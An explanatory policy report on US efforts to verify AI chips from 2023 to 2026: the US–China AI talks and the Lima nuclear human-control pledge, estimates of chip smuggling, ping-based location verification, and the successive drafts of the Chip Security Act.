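# US government moves on AI verification: talks with China, chip location checks and legislation, 2023 to 2026

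## Two kinds of verification, and how a chip's location is checked

Since 2023 the United States government has taken up the verification of artificial intelligence (AI) in diplomacy with China and in trade law. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the risks of AI at their summit in November 2023, and officials of both countries met on the subject in Geneva in 2024. In September 2026 President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. In trade law, the United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips, but smugglers have moved many of them to China, and officials and members of Congress have looked for ways to locate exported chips.

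"Verification" means different things in export enforcement and in international agreements. *Location verification* means checking that an exported AI chip is where its seller or owner says it is. *Compliance verification* means checking that a state keeps to a limit it has agreed to, as inspectors do under arms control treaties. A government that verifies locations is enforcing its own rules on its own country's products, so the US can make the check a condition of sale without China's agreement, but the check covers only American chips that have gone abroad. A limit agreed between the two rivals would also have to cover chips in American data centres and chips that China makes for itself, and inspectors would probably need to know what those chips were computing as well as where they were. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy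 and Strategy (IAPS), Avellar and Grunewald (2026) distinguish between verifying a chip's location, its user and its use, even within export enforcement. They think the same methods could one day help monitor international agreements on AI, which is a much larger claim than that they can help catch smugglers.

Both kinds of verification usually start from chips because chips are physical objects, large AI models need thousands of them, and very few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, reports that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors inside them, and two or three companies dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. The main exception is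 China's domestic supply chain, which matters much more for any mutual limit than for catching smuggled Nvidia chips.

### What the export controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The limits were based on arithmetic performance and network bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with the same performance but lower bandwidth, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules from November 2023 to cover those versions too. The new rules also blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they bought the chips, according to McGuire's *After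 Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations.

Since then, the US has both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. In April 2025 the US began requiring a licence for the H20, another chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip. BIS began to consider exports of H200-class chips to China case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

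The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's parent company is American. They also need a licence to send chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 760 H100s. BIS (2026) said this brings the controls on remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network without possessing them, into line with those on physical shipment.

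All of these rules govern a transaction, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they presuppose an ability to check users and detect diversion after the sale, which they do not supply. *Diversion* is the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its licence does not allow. It is easy to miss because a chip may pass from Nvidia to a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald note that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they had "knowledge" of the plan. Prosecutors have generally acted late. *5G CATS* (2026) includes an indictment from the autumn of 2026 which alleges that a Californian server business sent more than $300 million of Nvidia servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records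 long after the servers had gone.

### How large the smuggling is

Nobody has a count of the chips that have gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose dealings with China are under scrutiny. Senators repeatedly asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for the number when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. McGuire judged his answers "evasive and noncommittal".

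The available estimates of chip smuggling come from a handful of models. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but does not name its source. The closest match in number of chips is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates 466,000, with a 90 percent interval from 211,000 to 1,086,000. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity, and corresponds to about 378,000 actual chips. Epoch AI's median in the same unit is 660,000, or about a third of all the computing power in China.

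Epoch AI estimated the quantity in two ways, because every smuggled chip has to be diverted and then resold. For diversion, its researchers added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, discounted the total for allegations that may be false, and scaled it up for undetected cases. For resale, they multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market (38 to 150 in 2024) by the volume each might handle (roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year), then allowed for buyers who bypass the market. They ran both calculations many times with values drawn at random from the plausible ranges. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents for diversion and about 700,000 for resale. The headline figure is a weighted blend of the two estimates.

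The range matters more than the median because the inputs are uncertain. Two cases, Megaspeed and a scheme involving servers from the manufacturer Supermicro, make up about 90 percent of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's list, and courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations. The multiplier for undetected cases is even less certain. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diversion is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but acknowledges that the evidence is too weak to tell whether the share is 10 percent or 80 percent.

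Other evidence supports the order of magnitude. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) had estimated the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, but Epoch AI borrowed part of that model, so the two estimates are not independent. Trade statistics are a better cross-check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The available evidence supports a rough estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips.

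### How a ping bounds a chip's distance

*Ping-based location verification* means bounding a chip's distance from a trusted server by timing its reply to a signal. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne, worked out the idea for export enforcement. It uses a feature that advanced AI chips already have, a unique secret key with which each chip can prove its identity. A check goes like this:

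1. A trusted server at a known place, or "landmark", sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and tests the signature against its record of that chip.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The fresh number rules out a reply that someone prepared in advance, and the signature rules out a reply from a different chip. The rest is physics. The signal has to go out and come back, so

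distance ≤ speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum, so the distance between server and chip can be at most 150 km for each millisecond of round-trip time, whatever equipment lies between them. In glass fibre, light travels only about 200,000 km per second, which lowers the limit to 100 km per millisecond. This figure is more realistic because most long-distance traffic runs through fibre, but it is not guaranteed because radio links are faster.

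Suppose an owner says a chip is in Singapore, and the chip answers a Singapore server in 3 milliseconds. The chip is then within 450 km of the server (300 km if the signal went by fibre), so it is not in China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, or 26 through fibre.

The chip could still be outside Singapore, because the 450 km circle also includes Kuala Lumpur, part of Sumatra and the data centres of Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia. This hardly matters to an official whose only worry is China, but it matters more now that BIS also requires licences for Malaysia and Indonesia. Closer servers do not fully solve the problem, because the time the chip spends computing its signature counts towards the round trip, and each millisecond adds 150 km to the radius.

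A slow reply proves very little, because congested lines and indirect cable routes add delay, and an owner can add more on purpose. If the same chip answers in 40 milliseconds, it could be anywhere within 6,000 km, whether in Shenzhen or in the next rack, so the delay is at most a reason to look further. Only a fast reply settles the matter, because no one can shorten the time light needs to cover the distance.

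Most of the accuracy figures in the policy debate are for location estimates that are weaker than this bound. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how an operator can convert the delays to several landmarks into estimated distances and triangulate a position from them. The Chip Security Act, a bill, would require location checks on exported chips. A Foundation for American Innovation paper supporting it, also called *The Chip Security Act*, puts the median accuracy of such estimates at about 60 miles, so half of them are further off. All of them also assume that the network is behaving normally, which the hard bound does not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the method "relatively low precision", though it is precise enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen.

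The method is cheap by the industry's standards. Avellar and Grunewald, drawing on Brass and Aarne, estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of landmark servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. They think the system could be running in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to four. The shorter estimate looks reasonable for a basic version, because engineers have already built a rudimentary prototype on H100s and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software works on a similar principle.

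The method also has gaps. A chip can respond only when it has power and a network connection, so the method doesn't work during shipping and storage, when a good deal of diversion happens. Nor does a chip's location show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company or might belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. The ping would look the same in either case. Supporters of the bill see it as an advantage that the method reveals so little. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, stresses that the software would not let anyone see which models a chip is training or what data it is processing. That should reassure customers who worry about spying, but it also means that an inspector cannot tell from a ping alone whether a country is keeping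 to a limit on AI training.

### Inspections, inventories and company statements

Governments have older ways to find out where goods are. The comparison below draws mainly on Avellar and Grunewald.

| Method | Cost | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High: staff and travel for every visit | That particular chips were at the site that day | Anything that happens between visits |
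| Live video inspection | Lower: no travel | The same, with less confidence | Whatever is off camera |
| Short-notice return request | Shipping, plus trained staff and storage at US embassies | That a sampled chip was probably in the country | Every chip outside the sample |
| Inventories and shipping records | Low: software can do much of the review | That the paperwork is consistent | False entries, and resale by third parties |
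| Company statements and customer checks | Low | Who the buyer appeared to be before the sale | Everything after the sale |
| Ping-based location verification | Up to about $12.5 million a year for servers | That a chip is within some hundreds of kilometres of a server | Chips in transit or switched off, and who is using them |

On-site inspection is by far the most exact check, since an inspector can read the hardware's serial numbers and test whether it runs. But its usefulness depends on a list of what should be there, which BIS mostly lacks. BIS's records show cumulative shipments, and its general record-keeping rules do not require owners to keep inventory logs.

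Inventories can show that chips are unaccounted for, as they did at Megaspeed. According to press reporting used by Epoch AI, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by late 2025, and Nvidia counted about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is an excellent lead, but it does not show where the chips went or whether they reached China.

Statements by companies are the weakest evidence, because the party with something to hide often writes them. McGuire writes that Megaspeed received billions of dollars' worth of chips without a licence because on paper it was a Singapore company. Smugglers can try to get around any of these checks. Prosecutors allege, for example, that three men linked to Supermicro tried to deceive inspectors with dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore ask only that a check make evasion more expensive.

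### The CSET study

The most systematic comparison of methods so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published in October 2026. They reviewed five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation covered satellite positioning, estimates from the networks a chip connects to, and pings. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

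Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria, Feldgoise told Tavenner. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. Avellar and Grunewald disagree about mail-in inspections and rate random return requests as highly effective. This may be partly because their version assumes much that does not exist yet, including a central registry of chips and embassy staff who can recognise a substitute.

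To choose between the two methods that passed, the CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the expected number of diverted chips it would detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. Most of the cost of a ping system is fixed, so checking another thousand chips costs almost nothing, whereas another inspection requires another trip. This result concerns only value for money. The total number of smuggled chips either method would find depends on how much smuggling there is, and Feldgoise said no one knows whether 50 percent or 90 percent of it is undetected.

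Feldgoise expects location verification to produce leads, by flagging chips that are not where they should be, and to force smugglers to spend money on evading it. Some smugglers might give up, though Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how many. The study advises BIS to let companies begin with any method that meets the four criteria. CSET concludes from the cost comparison that a ping system with a few physical inspections would probably be most effective. Feldgoise sees the inspections as most useful for following up the leads.

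## The Biden–Xi talks and statements on AI, 2023 to 2024

US diplomacy with China on AI began with an agreement to hold talks, which Biden and Xi reached on 15 November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between the two governments. The Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists AI talks, with no reference to risk, among the areas for more dialogue. It gives more space to Xi's complaint that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests".

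The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result on AI a "modest deliverable" because the form and substance of the talks remained unclear. According to CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), there were rumours before the summit of a concrete agreement on AI, but five months after it the two governments had made little progress even in defining their working group.

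### The Geneva meeting

US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold a first formal meeting on AI, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's Reuters report, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May.

Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. The White House listed officials from its own staff and from the State and Commerce Departments. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, according to a Chinese readout translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs. His delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning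 commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

A US official told reporters beforehand that the talks would not focus on "any particular deliverables", according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). The two sides would exchange views on the technical risks of AI, with an emphasis on advanced systems. Martina and Hunnicutt reported that the Americans would not discuss technical collaboration or joint frontier research, and that US "technology protection policies" were "not up for negotiation". Those policies presumably included export controls, which Xi had complained about at Woodside. With no deliverables planned, the meeting was not going to produce a limit that would need verification.

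The governments issued separate readouts the next day (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, Associated Press).

| Subject | US readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI | The two sides exchanged perspectives on safety and risk management | The two sides presented their views of the risks and their measures to govern AI |
| Global rules | A global consensus based on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems | A widely accepted framework, with the United Nations in the leading role |
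| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" in the field of AI |
| Next steps | Open lines of communication on AI risk and safety | Carrying out what the two presidents had agreed at Woodside |

Neither readout includes a new commitment, a date for another meeting or any reference to monitoring. The Independent noted that the White House did not explain what it meant by misuse. It may have meant military uses, because a US official had complained before the meeting that China was deploying AI across its military and security agencies in ways that undermined the security of the US and its allies.

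### Why there was no second round

Both governments expressed interest in continuing the talks. In June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said the US wanted more dialogue, according to China-US Focus. The two governments could, for example, share how they were aligning frontier AI systems with human values. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Wang Yi near Beijing in late August. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) that the two sides had agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentions only "next steps" on AI safety and risk.

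The second round never happened. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, calls Geneva "the only such dialogue" under Biden in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Camp and Bachman (2025) write in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a Sandia National Laboratories report, that by April 2025 the Trump administration had not indicated whether it would continue the talks.

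Neither government appears to have given a reason, but American accounts agree that Geneva went badly. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, called the meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. McGuire puts more of the blame on Chinese motives. In his account, American technical experts outlined the greatest shared risks while Chinese diplomats complained about export controls, because Beijing saw the dialogue as a way to get the technology it needed to catch up. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) and *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describe the same mismatch.

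This account of American experts facing Chinese diplomats is probably slightly oversimplified. Chhabra and Center held policy posts, and Yang's delegation included the ministries that deal with technology. The readouts name only the delegation leaders, so it is hard to tell how much expertise either side had in the room. MacCarthy and Schonander also say the meeting focused on military applications, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence, since neither readout mentions military applications and neither delegation included a defence ministry.

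The timing may also have mattered, because the August meeting came just over two months before the US presidential election and both sides could easily put off a second exchange of views until they knew who had won.

### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, after Trump had won the election, and this time reached a more specific result. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) states that the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to ...". They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

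China published two English versions. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, matches the US wording on the need for human control over nuclear weapons, except that it uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed". It omits the sentence on military AI. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which the ministry's spokesperson issued a few hours later, includes that sentence and uses "affirmed" for the nuclear point. In the Chinese-language readout by Han and Yang of the state news agency Xinhua, the nuclear point is the last clause of a long sentence about AI. The two governments therefore agreed on the substance of the nuclear sentence, but China gave the broader point about military AI less prominence.

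The US had wanted such a statement for some time. It had committed to human control in 2022, according to *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute. Sullivan later announced that the administration would seek a global accord barring AI from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said the US would welcome a statement from China and Russia to match those of the US, Britain and France, according to The Japan Times (2024). Less than two weeks later, on the eve of the Geneva talks, a US official declined to comment on the chances of a joint pledge.

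China had declined to sign the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 55 countries have endorsed. At Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had also recently refused to sign a text from a conference in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked whether China had changed its position. Sullivan replied that there had been no agreement on the issue at Woodside and now there was one.

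China accepted a looser commitment than the American position. Dean had said that a nuclear decision "would only be made by a human being" and that the US would never defer it to AI, according to Fox News. The Lima sentence doesn't mention AI and is linked to it only by appearing in a paragraph about AI. It also leaves "human control" undefined. A government could argue that a human controlled the decision even if an AI system interpreted the radar data, ranked the targets and recommended a launch, and an officer had 30 seconds to approve it. The pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it doesn't limit AI in early warning or in the conventional forces whose actions could start a nuclear crisis. The word "maintain" also implies that both countries already comply.

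None of the texts provides a way to check the pledge, whether through inspections, exchanges of information about command systems, notice of changes or reviews. It is also hard to see how a check could work. Tracking chips would not help, because a system that could take over a launch decision might run on very few of them. Neither country is likely to let the other's inspectors into its nuclear command system. Even with full access, inspectors would struggle to tell whether an officer was making the decision or approving whatever the machine recommended.

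### What officials said about verification

Sullivan presented the pledge as a beginning. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter asked what the agreement would look like in more detail. Sullivan described no mechanism and said that "you need to start somewhere", with basic principles. He did not think there was an imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He worried about the longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with significant AI capabilities would be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds" on either subject.

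Another reporter asked whether Sullivan's phrase "nuclear risk reduction" referred to arms control. Sullivan said that arms control concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction covers practices that help avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He placed the Lima pledge under risk reduction and AI safety, which helps explain why it came without the counting and inspection associated with arms control treaties. He also said that he had no assurances that Trump would carry the agreement forward.

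After leaving office, Sullivan (2026) contrasted AI with nuclear technology in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. In a passage that Arab News carried, he argued that the line between peaceful nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency has a lot of experience policing it. With AI, the same model that speeds up scientific research can also help cause lethal harm. An inspector who found a large model in a data centre would therefore know little about whether its owner was breaking an agreement.

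McGuire, who worked on US–Russia arms control at the State Department before joining Biden's team, goes further and writes that any agreement that constrained China's AI development would be "impossible to verify". He gives no technical argument, and his main concern is that China would be unlikely to comply. He objects to agreements that limit AI development, but he calls the Lima pledge itself "sensible and important".

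### What the talks and the pledge were worth

The talks produced few concrete results. Geopolitechs saw "very limited consensus" and no material outcome at Geneva, and Singer writes that the meeting made no meaningful progress. Camp and Bachman call the outcomes of the whole effort modest and the Lima statement the most significant advance. Sullivan acknowledges that the statement may sound like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit". It required no concession from either country if neither intended to give AI control of its nuclear weapons.

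Others think a channel is worth having even when a meeting produces nothing. RSIS argued a week after Geneva that the talks had set an important precedent, and suggested discussing human control of nuclear weapons at the next ones. Hass, who has taken part in unofficial US–China dialogues on AI for seven years, says progress is "very jagged", with some meetings seeming to go nowhere before the dialogue suddenly becomes more productive. His colleague David Edelman compares the effort to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could talk about security without trusting each other. McGuire is sceptical of the comparison. He says that US–Soviet nuclear negotiations produced nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both sides into the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty nine months later, and that Chinese leaders have had no such experience.

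MacCarthy and Schonander make the best case for the declaration itself. They point out that each country thought it wise for its own reasons to keep humans in control, whether or not the other did the same, and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. They suggest that later understandings on AI could follow the same model.

By their argument, the pledge could also do without verification, because most leaders want to keep control of their own nuclear weapons and so have little reason to cheat. That could change if a government came to fear a first strike that killed its leaders. Automated retaliation might then look attractive, and the unverified 2024 pledge would give its rival little assurance.

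Limits on AI development are a harder case, since a country that cheated could gain a lead. McGuire thinks nuclear decisions are probably "a class of one", because he sees no other military capability in which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. He may be overstating this, but the Lima pledge is still a weak precedent for limits on training. Neither side had to give up anything it wanted, so neither had much need to check on the other.

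## Chip location checks in policy and law, 2025 to 2026

The talks with China had produced no limits to verify, and from 2025 the US put more effort into checks it could impose without Beijing's consent. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the Trump administration recommended exploring location verification two months later. By early December 2026, congressional leaders were preparing to attach a heavily revised version of the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill.

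### The Action Plan's recommendation

The administration published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. On export enforcement, the plan recommends that the Commerce Department, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute", so as to ensure that chips are not in countries of concern. It also recommends that Commerce work with intelligence officials on enforcement and monitor buyers more closely where the risk of diversion is high.

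The plan commits only to "explore" location verification, with no deadline or chosen method. More than 16 months later, BIS had still not made location verification a general condition of export. The clearest follow-up came in Congress. Representative Bill Huizenga, who sponsored the House version of the Chip Security Act, said the bill drew on technical assistance from the administration and feedback from industry, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's committee on China, said the bill would advance the plan "by implementing location verification". But sponsors often claim a president's support, and agencies often help draft bills that the White House has not endorsed.

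### How the bill changed

Under Cotton's *Chip Security Act* (2025), Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to require that every covered chip be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before it left for a foreign country. The bill defined a *chip security mechanism* broadly, as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security measure. Huizenga and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led the companion bill in the House.

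The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July 2025, doubled the main deadline to one year and listed the mechanisms that would qualify. Huizenga turned it into a proposed addition to that year's NDAA, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). The amendment was visibly unfinished, since it gave Commerce two years to complete a study but only one year to report the results, and it still contained a drafter's bracketed question about what record the bill required.

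The bill did not become law that year. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, which gave the bill new urgency. A week later, on 26 March, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new text. Huizenga's release, *UNANIMOUS*, gives the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) revised the text again, this time as an amendment to the House's next defence bill.

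The table compares the four stages. Its March 2026 entries rely on the clauses that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post that criticizes the act.

| | May 2025 bill | July and August 2025 drafts | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 NDAA amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Implement location verification | Implement or permit location verification | Show whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
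| Which mechanisms count | Any security measure | Audits, certifications by American companies, pings, or other methods that Commerce accepts | About four options, including audits and pings | Audits, attestations by American or other trusted companies, pings, or other methods and combinations |
| Main deadline | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| Duty to report | Licence holders must report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The same | The final rule must require a report when a check fails to rule out diversion | The final rule may require such a report |
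| Later requirements | Study within one year; Commerce must then impose any mechanism it judges appropriate | Study within two years; Commerce must impose the improvements it identifies | Study within two years; Commerce may impose improvements | The same as in March |

The most important change narrows what a check has to establish. Under the 2025 versions, a licence holder had to report any chip it learned was somewhere other than the location on its licence. Under the 2026 versions, a check has to establish only whether the chip has gone to a "destination of concern", which the June amendment defines as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names. If a reseller moved servers from Singapore to Johor, Malaysia, without permission, the move would be reportable under the 2025 versions, but under the 2026 versions only if Commerce had named Malaysia.

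That is a real loss, because smugglers often take chips through a neighbouring country first. But it also brings the bill closer to what the ping method can do, since it is far easier to use pings to show that a chip is not in China than to tell whether it is in Singapore or Johor.

The reporting duty first became stricter and then weaker. Under Cotton's bill, a company that never looked for its chips might have had no credible information to report. The March 2026 text required a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs, so BIS would learn of a chip that stopped responding. The June amendment replaced "includes" with "may include", so Commerce could issue a final rule without this duty, and BIS might not learn of failed checks.

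All versions start with the products covered by the codes BIS uses to classify advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. The 2025 drafts let Commerce narrow the scope to products marketed for AI data centres, and Huizenga's June amendment requires a similar limit. The amendment also excludes ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. Powerful graphics cards sold for gaming would presumably fall outside the Act, even if someone later put thousands of them in a data centre. The requirements also would not apply to any chip in the United States.

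The later-stage study also shrank. Cotton's bill required Commerce to examine "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways to alter the functions of illegally acquired chips. Both items had been dropped by August 2025. This hardly matters for catching smugglers, but workload verification was the part of the bill closest to compliance verification.

The June amendment strengthened some provisions. Cotton's bill let Commerce demand information only from holders of licences or other export authorisations, whereas the amendment extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, physically securing or distributing an exported chip. The 2025 drafts allowed Commerce to waive the requirements with seven days' notice to Congress if foreign competitors' chips were undermining the law. For a waiver, the June text requires 30 days' notice, consultation with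 three other departments and a finding that the rules conflict with national security.

It is hard to tell who asked for each change. Huizenga credited industry and the administration without linking either to a clause, and Rehman's assumption that chip industry lobbying lengthened the deadlines is a plausible guess. Some clauses do have obvious beneficiaries. TSMC benefits from an exemption for companies that manufacture chips without designing them. Under another clause, the Act does not direct Commerce to require physical changes for location verification, which spares Nvidia from having to redesign its hardware.

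If the June text became law in December 2026, Commerce would have to report its recommendations to Congress by about July 2027, propose regulations by September and issue a final rule by December. The first study of improvements would be due a year later, and Commerce could then take until the end of 2030 to require them. By then the chips in use would probably be several generations newer.

The direct cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March text would require the equivalent of ten more staff at BIS and cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The estimate covers writing rules, handling licence applications, searching for unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress. It includes nothing for a network of landmark servers or a large programme of inspections, so companies would presumably bear most of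 the cost of the checks.

### Objections from industry and from supporters

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions with him that the company could implement the measures. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

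Foster co-sponsored the bill, so his recollection of a private conversation is weak evidence on its own. The existing H100 prototype is better evidence. It is fairer to call the method untested than infeasible, because nobody seems to have tried it on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners were working hard to defeat it.

The association's objection is also much weaker because the bill does not require pings. Every version limits the main requirement to methods that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, and since July 2025 the drafts have listed audits as an alternative to pings. If pings turned out not to work, Commerce could choose another method.

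Supporters have sometimes described the bill as if it required technical measures. *Action Alert* (2026), from the advocacy group FDD Action, told members of Congress that the bill would make chip manufacturers implement "technical security measures", and Huizenga's release uses the same phrase. But a company could comply through audits or signed attestations if Commerce allowed it. Commerce may also vary the mechanisms by region and company, so it could ask an American cloud company for attestations while requiring pings from a reseller in Malaysia.

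Companies that sell location technology think the tools are ready. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues that smugglers repeatedly declare a permitted destination and then reship the chips to China, and that they depend on exporters being unable to check. The indictments describe the same tactic, but GeoComply sells location checks and has a commercial interest in their adoption.

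Rehman, who supports the bill and claims no legal expertise, makes the opposite complaint to industry's, that the definition refers to "periodic on-site audits or inventories" without requiring inspectors to arrive unannounced. An owner who knew the date could borrow chips for the day or set up dummy servers like those alleged in the Supermicro case. But "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, and the bill separately allows Commerce to verify a chip's location in whatever manner it thinks appropriate. Commerce could therefore fix the problem by regulation, though the bill does not guarantee that it would.

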